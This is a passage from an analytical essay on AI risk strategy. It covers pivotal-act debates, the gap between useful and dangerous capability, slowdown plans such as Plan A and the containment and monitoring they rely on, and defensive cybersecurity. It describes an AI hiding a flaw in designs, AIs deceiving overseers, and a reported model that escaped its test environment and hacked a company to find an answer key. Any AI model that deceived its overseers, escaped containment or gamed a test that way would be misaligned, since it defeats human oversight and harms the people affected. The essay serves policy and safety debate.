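The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded as the Singularity Institute, made an earlier form of the argument. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) started from a good long-run future and worked backward, asking at each step what had most likely come before.

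Humanity needs a stable period to make good decisions about the long run without hurrying, and someone first has to end the acute risk period. MIRI expected this to require some new technology, and thought the most likely way to get it soon enough was to have AGI systems do the research. The developers would give the AI a fairly small set of concrete tasks in science and engineering. They would build it with only the capabilities it needed for those tasks, since each extra capability makes it harder to align. MIRI called such a system "minimal aligned AGI".

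*Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* corrects some readers who took this to mean that developers should do the minimum of alignment work, and others who took it for MIRI's own plan to build AGI. The list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well. MIRI thought other routes were less likely but still worth pursuing.

The 2017 version requires much less autonomy than the image of chip-eating machines suggests. MIRI gave "solving the full alignment problem for fully autonomous AGI systems" as an example of work for the stable period after the acute danger. To end the danger, the AI only had to carry out particular research tasks, and people could then use the resulting technology. Such an AI could be very powerful and still count as supervised.

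But the people carrying out the plan would need tight security, trustworthy leadership, a detailed understanding of how their own system solved problems, and enough of a lead to spend substantial time on safety. In 2017, MIRI believed that no project met all these conditions. The lead now looks like the hardest one to meet, because competitors are only months behind.

### From a dangerous AI to an autonomous one

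The five premises support a conclusion about danger but don't directly address autonomy. "Weak" in "pivotal weak act" refers to what an AI is able to do, and an AI may be able to do terrible things even if people take every action themselves. Someone who thinks that only an autonomous system could be decisive must also claim that power on this scale requires open-ended action in the world, in situations nobody planned for, and that people could not carry out the plan themselves from the AI's designs.

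Later in the same list, Yudkowsky comes close to making the second claim. He argues that a plan people could not have thought of must rest on facts they don't know, so they can't work out everything that would happen if they followed it. He imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold.

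An AI that designs while people build is a test case for both claims. It would run on isolated computers, like the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and return only drawings and instructions.

Suppose an AI designs the machines that burn GPUs but does nothing in the outside world, and people in a laboratory assemble the first machines. Once released, the machines have to recognize their targets in places nobody has listed, without hurting anyone or wrecking equipment that people depend on, and no person could approve each step. The AI is a tool here, but the machines are an autonomous system, so the claim about open-ended action holds for this act.

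Suppose an AI designs a vaccine. People can run the trials, build the factory and staff the clinics, so the AI doesn't have to act autonomously. They don't need to understand the design completely either, if they can test it and failures show up during the test and are survivable. A medieval builder with a design for an air conditioner he didn't fully understand could make one and feel whether the room got colder before installing them throughout the palace.

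People checking an AI's design might miss a deliberate flaw. Yudkowsky imagines an AI hiding the code for a new superintelligence in the design of a machine, where it would do nothing until people had built the machine. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is far too confident that people couldn't check an AI's proposals, because in almost every field of research it is much easier to verify an idea than to come up with it. That seems right for most honest mistakes. It is less clear for a flaw that a superhuman designer has deliberately hidden, because ordinary research offers few precedents.

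Four kinds of design show where the difficulty comes from. They are illustrations, and nobody has built the first.

| What the AI designs | What happens afterwards | Can people try it out gradually? | Would it stop other developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that burn GPUs | The machines act alone, everywhere | Hardly, since the first attack alerts everyone | Yes, until someone rebuilds |
| Software that wipes rivals' data | People or AI agents launch it | Only on copies of the rivals' systems | For a while, if the rivals have no backups |
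| A pulse device that disables computers in an emergency | Officials decide when to fire it | Yes | Only if officials find the dangerous system in time |
| A vaccine or a software repair | People distribute it | Yes | No, but it limits the damage |

For single acts, the pattern supports Yudkowsky's argument. Designs that people can test at leisure and operate themselves don't force anybody to stop, while designs that force a stop depend on surprise, which rules out gradual trials and public approval.

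Time pressure makes this worse. If people need two years to build what the AI has designed and the nearest rival is six months behind, the rival will have a year and a half to use its own system before they finish. This delay is a better reason to doubt that people could carry out the plan than a failure to understand it, since they might understand it and still be too slow.

This argument assumes that other developers would resist, so the act has to be fast and happen everywhere at once. If they agreed to stop, people could openly build whatever they needed, test it, and correct it when it went wrong, and both of the added claims would lose most of their support.

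### Whether small contributions can add up

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that there is a good chance powerful AI will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, and that stopping everyone from building it would be a very hard political problem. But he disputes the inference that, because a weak AI does not stop others from building powerful AI, somebody must do one very large thing. He thinks the risk can fall a great deal without any single act being pivotal.

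He lists three ways in which well-behaved AI could shorten the dangerous period. It could speed up alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly enough that people act on it, and use up the "free energy", or easy opportunities, that a hostile AI would need for explosive growth. If ordinary AI systems have already repaired the software flaws and taken the profitable online work, a hostile AI that escapes will find fewer computers to break into and fewer ways to earn money.

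The earlier example of five developers, with a total risk of about 4.9 percent a year, shows how this might work. Suppose better safety research halves each developer's risk, cutting the total to about 2.5 percent. Two of the five then stop after seeing a frightening demonstration, and the total falls to 1.5 percent. If defenses block half of the remaining catastrophes, it falls to about 0.75 percent. None of these measures would count as pivotal, yet together they remove more than five-sixths of the yearly risk.

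The calculation assumes that the measures work independently, which a defender of the pivotal-act argument would dispute. One AI system far more capable than all the others might defeat every measure at once, in which case adding more measures wouldn't help. Gradual progress isn't enough to answer this objection, because it helps only if useful abilities arrive before dangerous ones.

How much risk is acceptable in a single decisive act depends on what gradual measures can achieve. Yudkowsky writes that he would accept a powerful AI that performed a pivotal task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. This is not absurd if the alternative is doing nothing, since a constant hazard of 5 percent a year adds up to more than 50 percent after 14 years. But if many gradual measures could make the same hazard halve every two years, the total would stay near the 16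 percent calculated earlier, and a gamble at nearly even odds would be reckless. The two men's disagreement about drastic acts is therefore largely a disagreement about how well gradual measures would work.

### Whether the power has to come from AI

Christiano also disputes the claim that stopping the others takes an extremely powerful AI. In many of the acts Yudkowsky discusses, one laboratory would gain overwhelming military superiority and then use it for something fairly limited, such as restricting who may own powerful computers. A laboratory with that much force could also dictate a new world order, so existing states would treat it as a threat to their survival. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly governments would respond. He admits that persuading governments to impose the same restriction would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he thinks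 its chances are much better than the overall odds of survival Yudkowsky gives.

A reader of Andrew Critch's essay *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) described this as a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build a perfectly obedient superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, while the undisputed ruler of the world would need no technology. Everyone else needs some of both, and the less they have of one, the more they need of the other.

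This seems to me the weakest point in Yudkowsky's argument.

The phrase "more than people have without AI" is true only while important governments are unwilling to act. The United States and China can each close a data center on their own territory without new science. If both were willing, most of the power that premise 4 requires would already exist.

### Whether one actor has to do it

Critch, an AI researcher, wrote that he had heard the case for a forcible pivotal act from dozens of people, at least a dozen of them serious. In the version he heard, AGI could cause human extinction, and if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will eventually build an unsafe one. The conclusion is that the first group should use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware.

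Critch accepts the danger. He also accepts the claim about other projects, except that he would replace "the group allows" with "the world allows". With that change, the conclusion no longer follows. A company will probably develop other surprising capabilities long before it has AGI. It can show these to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation, so the company doesn't have to do everything itself at the last minute.

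He adds that planning a forcible act does harm on its own. The laboratory would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and such people would find it hard to trust outsiders or, eventually, one another. Employees change jobs, so rivals would hear about the plan. Fearing for their property and perhaps their physical safety, those rivals would rush to build powerful AI first and take less care, which would increase the danger the plan was meant to reduce.

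Critch thinks humanity should have devices that can disable computers with an electromagnetic pulse, for emergencies such as an AI that has escaped onto the internet. But he objects to AGI developers planning to build them.

His second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), develops this into an alternative. A pivotal outcome is a change large enough to put humanity on a safer path. A pivotal process reaches that outcome through many people and institutions, each doing a part. Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse emitters can shut down equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed, built and installed the parts in their own jurisdictions.

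Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that there are no pivotal weak acts. But unlike Yudkowsky, he argues that if it is so dangerous for any single actor to bring about the whole change, nobody should encourage single actors to try.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the proposal only sounded gentler because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to a country that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" "to be frank about these things being scary". His challenge is fair, because sharing the work among institutions removes the problem of one laboratory threatening everybody, but someone would still have to deal with a country that refused.

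Other readers tried to make the immune system more concrete. One described how detection computers could send simple encrypted alerts to a separate supervising machine, with a person reviewing each alert before the system acted. That would be supervised AI, and hacking it would be difficult. It is more likely to fail by missing a rogue AI, since nobody knows how to define what one looks like in network traffic. If it responded to every suspicion instead, it would shut down computers everywhere. A second reader pointed out that the detector would need frequent updates to keep up with new AI, and that every update gives an attacker a way in.

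Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, welcomed pivotal processes as an option but did not want people to rule out pivotal acts. Each extra institution adds delay and another place where the plan can fail, and he expected the most careful projects to have the least time to spare. He also distinguished a policy that is unlikely to cause harm from one that is unlikely to be followed by harm. When US regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they prevented any harm that bad tests might have done, but the lack of testing did much more harm. A laboratory that renounces drastic action likewise becomes less dangerous itself, but does not necessarily make the world safer.

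Bensinger estimated a roughly 2 to 5 percent chance that, if anything saves the future, it will be a pivotal process. Someone arguing with him gave about the same figure for planned pivotal acts. Neither had data that could change the other's mind. They disagreed mainly about whether AI would advance in sudden jumps and how badly things would go if nobody did anything drastic.

### What happens after the chips burn

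Other critics doubt that the effect of a single act would last. After the GPUs were burned, engineers would still know how to make them and governments would still want them. Ordinary processors can do some of the same work, and chip designers could disguise new chips from the machines sent to destroy them. The nearest government might arrest the team and seize its AI. The public would probably resist if nobody had explained why it could no longer have such computers. To make the effect last, the team would have to control what everyone else builds for as long as the danger continues.

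A defender can reply that a team able to burn every GPU on Earth could also take whatever further steps were necessary. That may well be true, but the plan would then require permanent rule instead of a single act. That rule would need as much upkeep as a treaty but, unlike a treaty, would be imposed on people who never agreed to it. The objection therefore supports the claim that stopping everyone takes great power, but it casts doubt on whether any single act could do it.

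### Which premises depend on evidence

How fast capability spreads is the only question here with good measurements, but they cover hacking and general ability, not systems able to destroy the world. Such a system might need so much computing power that few others could build one soon after, or it might leak within a week.

The claim that partial restraint only delays the catastrophe is a forecast about governments and companies. Whether weak AI can stop those who don't restrain themselves depends partly on how people use it. It might contribute by helping inspectors or persuading legislators, but only experience can show how much.

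The claim about passive safety is nearly true by definition for forcible acts and an open factual question for everything else. Events in 2026 provide a little evidence on it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents at OpenAI began to break loose in May, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI failed to contain these agents even though they were nowhere near able to stop every rival developer, so trouble can begin well below the level of a pivotal act. The incidents don't show that agents of this strength could have done catastrophic harm, which is what the premise concerns.

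Finally, Yudkowsky notes that people have looked for pivotal weak acts and found none. This is some evidence for his conclusion, but it comes from a small community looking mostly for a single act that one laboratory could carry out. Such a search could easily miss a combination of ordinary measures, because none of them would be pivotal on its own.

### MIRI's position now

MIRI no longer counts on a well-run AI project to end the danger. Until about 2022, it mainly did technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI safely. By the end of 2025, it had turned to warning the public and advising policymakers, and it wanted international coordination to stop the race to superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity (MIRI, 2025). *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025), an account of MIRI's views, states that "a sufficiently aggressive policy response" can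 avert catastrophe.

MIRI's technical pessimism has not changed. In May 2026, it repeated that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI using present methods, and pointed to widespread calls for an international ban (MIRI, 2026). Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have drafted such a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe applications.

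The political outlook has changed since the 2022 argument, which took the opposition of other developers and governments as given. Yudkowsky allowed one exception, a worldwide halt, but treated it as out of reach. In autumn 2026 Aaron Scher wrote, in a statement that MIRI's leaders endorsed, that policymakers had only recently become aware of the danger, after MIRI had been warning of it for over two decades. If governments did agree to a halt, they would enforce it mostly with powers they already have, such as inspecting and closing data centers, and would need AI mainly to help find out who was cheating.

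## The gap between useful and dangerous levels of capability

Many partial measures can add up to safety only if AI becomes good at protective work before it can overpower the people it works for. Yudkowsky thinks AI cannot become good at any work that would stop other developers before it reaches that point. In a 2025 essay on using AI to make AI safer, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher now at Anthropic, takes seriously the possibility of a "sweet spot", a range of capability in which AI can radically improve safety but has no way to disempower humanity. If such a range exists and AI stays in it long enough, AI could do much of the work of stabilizing the dangerous period.

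### The two thresholds

The useful threshold is the level of capability at which AI can greatly improve work on a protective task. It varies by task. For example, helping rival governments coordinate may take less capability than doing AI alignment research.

The dangerous threshold is the capability at which AI could disempower humanity despite the precautions in place. People can raise this threshold by improving the precautions. An AI that could take over from an open network with nobody watching might have no chance inside an isolated data center where people and monitoring software read everything it writes. More secure software and faster vaccine production elsewhere also raise the threshold, because they leave an escaped AI with fewer ways to do harm. AI can help build all of these defenses, so time spent between the useful and dangerous thresholds can widen the gap.

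Limits on autonomy also count as precautions. Carlsmith notes that an AI may be unable to disempower humanity because it isn't an agent. Cutting off a model's outside access, or requiring approval for its actions, raises the level of capability at which it becomes dangerous without changing the model itself. These limits widen the gap only for work that people can supervise without losing most of the benefit.

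Once an AI passes the dangerous threshold, people depend on it choosing not to take over. Carlsmith calls this range of capability the "spicy zone" and thinks the danger varies within it. An AI that could take over only if many copies cooperated on one difficult plan is less worrying than one that could succeed alone in several ways. He doubts that precautions alone could contain a superintelligent agent, so anyone who builds one will probably have to rely on its motives.

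Keeping AI capability between the useful and dangerous thresholds prevents a takeover by AI, but defenders still have to deal with people who deliberately misuse it. An AI far below the dangerous threshold may still help someone make a pathogen, and GLM-5.3 already builds complete attacks on software for anyone who downloads it.

### More than one kind of capability

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Carlsmith's essay that putting the two thresholds on a single scale is an obvious oversimplification, though a reasonable one in a toy model if readers remember that it is a toy. He was more critical of the idea that there is one safe limit, because each developer has its own level of capability and its own limit on what it can handle, and humanity's survival depends on all of them. The limit could also mean either the most capable AI a company could handle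 if it did everything right or the most capable one it would handle safely in practice.

Carlsmith replied that he had named many of these complications in an earlier essay, including the many dimensions of capability and the large number of developers. He had tried more complicated versions of the model and decided that they weren't worth the loss of simplicity.

That is a fair defense of a toy model, but whether a gap exists for any particular task depends on the complications. To disempower humanity, an AI would probably need several abilities at once, such as hacking, deceiving its overseers, planning over months, and acquiring money and computers. Lacking one of them might stop it. A protective task needs a different set of abilities. The gap for that task is the stretch of progress between AI having every ability the task requires and having every ability a takeover requires.

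An AI that searches software for flaws already has one of the dangerous abilities, because hackers need the same skill, while an AI that proves theorems may have none of them. Whether an AI is in the gap between useful and dangerous therefore depends on the task it is used for.

### How the gap can fail to help

The simplest problem is that there may be no gap. By the time AI can radically improve safety, it may already be able to disempower humanity, and Carlsmith allows that it could gain the dangerous ability first.

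The case that useful levels of capability are also dangerous is strongest in alignment research. A safe AI has to withstand attempts to corrupt it, so an AI that can design one must be very good at thinking like an attacker. It must also understand how an AI could deceive its developers, since preventing such deception is part of the task. This understanding might enable it to deceive its own overseers.

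However, understanding deception is easier than practicing it under strict control. Unlike a human con artist's targets, overseers can restart an AI without its memories, put the same question to several copies that cannot communicate, and examine its internal activity while it answers. AI might therefore do useful alignment research while still some way below the dangerous threshold, though nobody knows how far below.

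Even if the gap exists, AI development could move through it too quickly. AI that speeds up protective work can also speed up AI research, which produces more capable AI that speeds up research further. Carlsmith describes a second feedback loop, in which people use AI to improve safety, which lets them safely use more capable AI to improve safety again. His strategy can work only if this safety loop keeps pace with the research loop or people slow the research loop down.

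Carlsmith worries that AI will be able to automate research on making AI more capable long before it can automate safety research. One likely reason is that AI learns well from quick, clear scores. Developers can score a more capable model on a benchmark within hours, but nobody has a comparable score for whether a safety method will still work on a much smarter system.

Companies' priorities add to the problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*) that he would prefer AI companies to automate other people's jobs first and their own last, but they are doing the opposite.

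Even a long gap won't help if people can't get useful protective work from the models. Researchers may be unable to tell good safety work from bad, or the AI may sabotage the work. Companies may give protective work too little computing power because other projects are more profitable. People may also find it hard to tell when AI has entered the gap, so they could miss the best time to slow down.

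### How much time a gap provides

Suppose, for illustration, that AI progressing at full speed would take 9 months to go from useful to dangerous, and that the protective work takes 30 months even with AI's help. If nobody slows down, AI crosses the dangerous threshold 21 months before the work is done.

Slowing progress to a third of its speed stretches the 9-month gap to 27 months, 3 months short of the 30 people need to finish the work. Better precautions might raise the dangerous threshold by 3 months' worth of progress, but at full speed that extends the gap only to 12 months. With both measures, the gap lasts 36 months and people finish with 6 months to spare.

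| | Existing precautions | Better precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 9 months | 12 months |
| One third of full speed | 27 months | 36 months |

In general, if the gap is worth G months of progress at full speed, better precautions add P months, and progress runs at a fraction s of full speed, the time available is

T = (G + P) / s.

The same precautions add 3 months to the gap at full speed and 9 months at a third of that speed, so slowing down makes precautions more valuable. It also makes errors in estimating their value more serious. If the better precautions turn out to be worth 1 month of progress instead of 3, the gap lasts only 30 months, which leaves no margin.

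The calculation assumes that everyone near the frontier slows down. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) describes "burning a lead", in which one developer gets far enough ahead to slow down alone and spend the time on safety. Suppose the leader slows to a third of full speed when it reaches the useful threshold, while a rival six months behind continues at full speed. The rival reaches the useful threshold in month 6 and the dangerous one in month 15, or in month 18 if it takes the better precautions too. The protective work is half done by month 15.

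A rival that copies much of its progress from the leader would slow down as well. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this is largely true of Chinese developers, and that American regulation would therefore slow China too. In the example, people would get the 30 months they need only if the rival took twice as long.

### When to slow down

Carlsmith points out that if competition or impatience limits how long people can hold back AI development, they should save the slowdown for the gap, when AI can do the most with the extra time. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by a member of Kokotajlo's team, goes further and argues that slowing down too early can leave the world worse off. An early slowdown may use up political support and the lead over other developers, while computing power keeps accumulating for whoever resumes the race.

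The essay compares a well-managed five-year slowdown, in which AI does much of the safety research, with ten years at a low level of capability. If, for illustration, weaker AI doubled the pace of safety research and stronger AI multiplied it by ten, ten years with the weaker AI would produce 20 years' worth of research, while five years with the stronger AI would produce 50. Early research may also transfer poorly to later systems. If AI development had paused before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, safety researchers would later have had to discard much of their work.

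But there are good reasons not to wait. Carlsmith himself doubts that the amount of restraint available is fixed, since early efforts could give governments practice, build coalitions and make later limits easier to accept. Developers who race toward dangerous capabilities while promising to slow down at the last moment also give others little reason to believe them. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they wanted to, which might happen before the ideal moment to slow down arrives.

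### Earlier tools and narrower systems

Besides slowing down and adding precautions, people can make AI useful sooner. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that developers have some control over when particular applications arrive. They favor tools that help people understand a fast-changing situation, help rivals reach agreements, or address specific dangers, such as tools for automated alignment research. To speed these tools up, developers could collect training data early, build the surrounding software and set aside computing power. Even a small head start could matter if a protective ability then arrives before the dangerous one it is meant to counter.

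In the worked example, suppose this preparation makes AI useful one month of full-speed progress earlier. The gap then lasts 10 months at full speed, or 30 months at a third of that speed, which is exactly enough without any better precautions.

Early work can be wasted if the next model makes it unnecessary. Carlsmith lists this as a risk of his strategy, along with the possibility that safety work will speed up dangerous development. The best early work is therefore slow preparation that a better model can't replace, such as getting hospitals to share outbreak data or training officials to use a new inspection tool. When a later model arrives, the data and the trained officials will already be in place.

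Keeping systems narrow also widens the gap, because it raises the level of capability at which they become dangerous. A system trained only to design proteins could help with vaccines without learning to hack a server or persuade its operators of anything. It could become far better than any person at that task while lacking most of what a takeover requires.

Narrow systems work less well for alignment research, which requires an understanding of people, software and deception. They can also be dangerous if misused, since some knowledge that helps design a vaccine may also help design a pathogen. And a developer that already has a strong general model has little commercial reason to train a separate narrow model for each task.

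### Where Plan A would pause

The most detailed plan for stopping inside the gap is the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* (July 2026), a scenario in which Thomas Larsen, Kokotajlo and four others set out what they think governments should do. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group thinks people can slow superintelligence down enough for the world to get ready, but does not expect them to prevent it altogether.

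In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. AI then advances slowly until the mid-2030s, when development pauses at "top-expert-dominating AI". Kokotajlo described this to 80,000 Hours as AI that matches top human experts in basically every profession but is cheaper and faster. Without the agreement, developers in the scenario would have reached this level in 2030. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, but the plan allows the pause to continue until alignment is solved.

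Kokotajlo also used the phrase "sweet spot" for this level. He thinks AI at this level would be weak enough to control with fairly ordinary techniques, yet strong enough to transform the economy and greatly speed up safety research. He believes human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade to solve alignment, but that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, might do it in a few years.

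The pause is safe only if the containment works. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes AIs running in guarded data centers with outside connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Guards search people for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries monitor everything the models do and report anything suspicious to humans. Researchers also build some deliberately misaligned models, under even stricter control, to learn what they would try. Alexander writes that these measures would not contain a true superintelligence, so the pause comes before anyone builds one.

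Developers would also accept some loss of efficiency in return for safety, which researchers call a safety tax. Many current models reason in written text that overseers can read. A future design might pass on information in a form that nobody can read but need much less computing power for the same result. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* proposes that governments ban that design during a slowdown and let developers use more chips instead.

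The group does not want to pause at a much lower level of capability because it doubts that any agreement will last. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously weakening within ten years. If a slowdown may last only a few years, people need to get as much safety work as possible out of each one. The writer puts the chance of a great future at 95 percent with a well-executed ten-year Plan A, 50 percent with a crude slowdown of the same length and 20 percent with no slowdown. These are personal guesses, and Kokotajlo is less optimistic, putting the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments adopt the plan.

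Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises a serious objection to pausing so close to the dangerous threshold. In the scenario, software progress stops, but the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the agreement then collapses, developers can resume with far more chips. Suppose reaching the threshold would have taken six more months at the old speed. At ten times that speed, it would take less than three weeks. Plan A would respond by making the new data centers easy to destroy, so its safety depends on people actually destroying them during an international crisis.

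Some of the AI in the plan would also be hard to describe as supervised. Models doing research in sealed data centers could still count as supervised, as the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem did. But in the scenario, AI and robots do so much of the world's work that only 8 percent of Americans have paid jobs by 2036 or 2037. People couldn't approve each important decision when there are so many, and an AI that runs factories has much more access than one that writes research papers. A pause that used only research models would give up much of the economic growth but leave fewer ways for a takeover to begin.

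### Plans that would stop lower

The AI Futures Project compares its proposal with "Plan S", which would stop AI progress outright. In the version Kokotajlo discussed with 80,000 Hours, people could keep using existing models and build data centers to run them, but nobody could create new models. The agreement MIRI's researchers drafted takes much the same approach.

Stopping at existing models gives regulators a simpler rule to enforce. Under Plan A, they must repeatedly decide whether the next increase in capability is safe, and one serious mistake could take AI past the dangerous threshold. They also have to get dozens of companies to carry out the precautions properly for years. Under Plan S, they mainly have to detect forbidden training.

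Today's AI could still bring considerable benefits. Kokotajlo expects that even after a complete halt, people would find new uses for existing models, leading to two decades of change on the scale of the internet. His main objection to a halt is that it would eventually break down and progress would then resume at full speed. A secret project could also catch up more easily if the public ones stood still. He said he might switch to something like Plan S if it proved more feasible and more stable.

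According to Carlsmith, MIRI's leaders thought as of early 2024 that humanity should stop attempting alignment at its current level of ability and use a long halt to make people smarter first, for instance by running human minds on computers. The enhanced people would then work out alignment. This plan avoids relying on AI that might deceive its users, but it would probably require a much longer halt than Plan A.

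The choice between these plans depends largely on whether containment works for AI as capable as top experts. If it does, stopping at today's models gives up much of the help AI could provide. If it doesn't, Plan A's reasoning implies a lower stopping point. Developers can test the containment before AI reaches that level, but the tests can't guarantee that an AI will reveal everything it could do. Kokotajlo himself warns that a capable, misaligned AI might hide its aims until hiding them no longer mattered.

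### Where the models of December 2026 stand

AI has passed the useful threshold for some tasks, as the defenders' work with Mythos Preview and the Navier–Stokes proof show. But people could check those results quickly, so the results are weaker evidence about tasks with no quick test, such as judging whether a safety method will work on future AI.

The models had not reached Plan A's stopping point when Kokotajlo spoke to 80,000 Hours in July, though he said that it "doesn't seem that far away". Some protective tasks require much less capability. An AI can find errors in computer code without matching the best diplomat and the best biologist, so defenders can start on such tasks before AI reaches Plan A's stopping point.

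The level of capability at which AI becomes dangerous is harder to locate. In the incident at OpenAI, a model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment, then hacked the AI company Hugging Face in search of an answer key. Kokotajlo sees this as a real case of a model combining several familiar abilities. Anyone who assumed the test environment was secure would have estimated the dangerous level to be higher than it was.

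Yet escaping from a test takes much less capability than disempowering humanity, and the model was only trying to cheat. Kokotajlo's team has run about a hundred exercises in which people play governments, companies and AIs. In three or four of them, an escaped AI moved between collections of laptops while the police hunted for it. Though it was the smartest player, it had too little computing power for serious AI research and needed human allies. These games are weak evidence about what a real AI could do, but they show why an escaped AI might still need many more abilities and resources to take over.

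The absence of a takeover also doesn't prove that current models are below the dangerous level, since an AI might be able to take over but have no reason to. At most, the evidence shows that current models are probably in the gap for finding software flaws and for some mathematics. We don't know how much more capable they can become before they reach the dangerous level.

The gap also differs between copies of a model. A developer's precautions around its own model don't contain an equally capable open-weight model that someone runs privately. The capability level at which such copies become dangerous depends on how well everyone else has secured their software and prepared for outbreaks.

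## Defending computers and public health with supervised AI

Defenders can do some of the work of protecting computers and public health before an attack, such as repairing a program or fitting air filters in a school. This preventive work usually leaves time for a person to approve what an AI proposes. Responding to an attack under way, for instance by disconnecting a computer that an intruder has taken over, may not leave enough time for approval, which is the main reason to think that defense might need autonomous AI.

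### How much time approval costs

Suppose an AI takes 1 day to find a flaw in a widely used program and 2 days to write a repair, and a person takes 1 day to check and approve it. Installing the repair everywhere takes another 60 days, because some owners wait for a quiet weekend or forget. The whole job takes 64 days, and removing the human approval would save 1 day.

| Change | Days until the last computer is safe |
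|---|---|
| None | 64 |
| Nobody has to approve the repair | 63 |
| The AI finds and repairs the flaw instantly | 61 |
| Installation takes 20 days | 24 |

Approval takes only 1 day in 64, and it also protects against mistakes. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. An AI that distributed repairs without anyone checking them could cause a similar failure.

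Slow installation gives attackers time to work out the flaw from the published repair, as GLM-5.3 did with the Firefox fixes. If an attacker needs one day to do this and owners install the repair at an even rate over 60 days, the average computer stays open to attack for about 29 days. If owners installed it over 7 days, the average would fall to about 2.5 days.

During a cyberattack, getting human approval can take longer than the attack itself. Suppose an intruder needs 20 minutes to copy a company's customer records, and the manager who has to approve disconnecting the server takes 30 minutes to answer. The company loses the records even if its AI detects the intruder in the first second.

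### Why good AI might not protect the world from bad AI

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that even powerful AGI in the hands of well-meaning people would often fail to stop an AGI that nobody controls. One reason is that attacking may be easier than defending. To black out a city, an attacker needs only one way into the power grid, but the grid's operators have to close every one. The offense-defense balance measures how much a defender must spend to cancel a given effort by an attacker. If it takes ten dollars to cancel each dollar of attack, the defender needs at least ten times the attacker's money to win.

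The owners of a good AI may also refuse to give it much power, since they can't be sure that it is good. A careful hospital won't let an AI rearrange its network without approval, but an AI that has escaped can act without waiting for permission. Sensible owners supervise an AI when they don't fully trust it, so if Byrnes is right, the limits that make a supervised AI safe to use also make it a poor defender.

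Laws and ordinary morality restrict defenders further. Byrnes writes in another essay, in a passage Max Ra quoted in a comment, that an out-of-control AGI can steal resources, lie to people and cause pandemics or blackouts, and doesn't have to get people with different aims to agree. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* considers what the law would allow defenders to do. A security company's AI could protect its clients' machines but would have few legal options on anyone else's. A police AI would have to wait for a crime and stay within its own country. An army's AI could act abroad, but might start a war. Defenders might know which foreign server a hostile AI was running on and have no lawful way to stop it.

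Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, social resilience or global coordination would solve these problems. He sees a few drastic possibilities, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, relying on a friendly AGI that no longer accepts human correction, or building a worldwide defense system after an AGI has caused a catastrophe. He considers all of them unlikely.

Defenders have advantages too. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* lists among them money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. Defenders can also read their own source code, and they sometimes get the strongest models months before attackers do. An intruder needs only one way in but then has to take many steps unnoticed. One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps. If defenders had a 5 percent chance of noticing each step, the intruder would finish unseen only about 19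 percent of the time.

Distrust and legal limits also hinder emergency response more than preparation. An AI that proposes repairs needs no power over a hospital's network, so the owners' distrust delays repairs only by the one day that approval takes. A software maker can repair its own product without breaking any law. Byrnes's argument is therefore weaker the more of the protective work people can do in advance.

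Attackers keep a strong advantage wherever a single success is enough. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls this a "single domain theorem", meaning that the whole defense fails if attackers can win in one domain and that win is enough to take over. This is closer to a restatement of the problem than a theorem, but it explains why good computer security can't make up for having no protection against pathogens.

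### What automatic repair achieved in DARPA's contest

The US military research agency DARPA held a two-year contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, to test whether software could repair other software with no people involved. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code based on real open-source programs, in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws. The rules forbade human interaction. According to Trail of Bits (2025), the company that came second, systems earned points for finding a flaw, proving that it existed and repairing it correctly, and speed and accuracy also counted.

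DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and repaired 43 (68 percent), up from 37 and 25 percent in the semifinal a year earlier. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair, and each task cost about $152. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote repairs for 11 of them.

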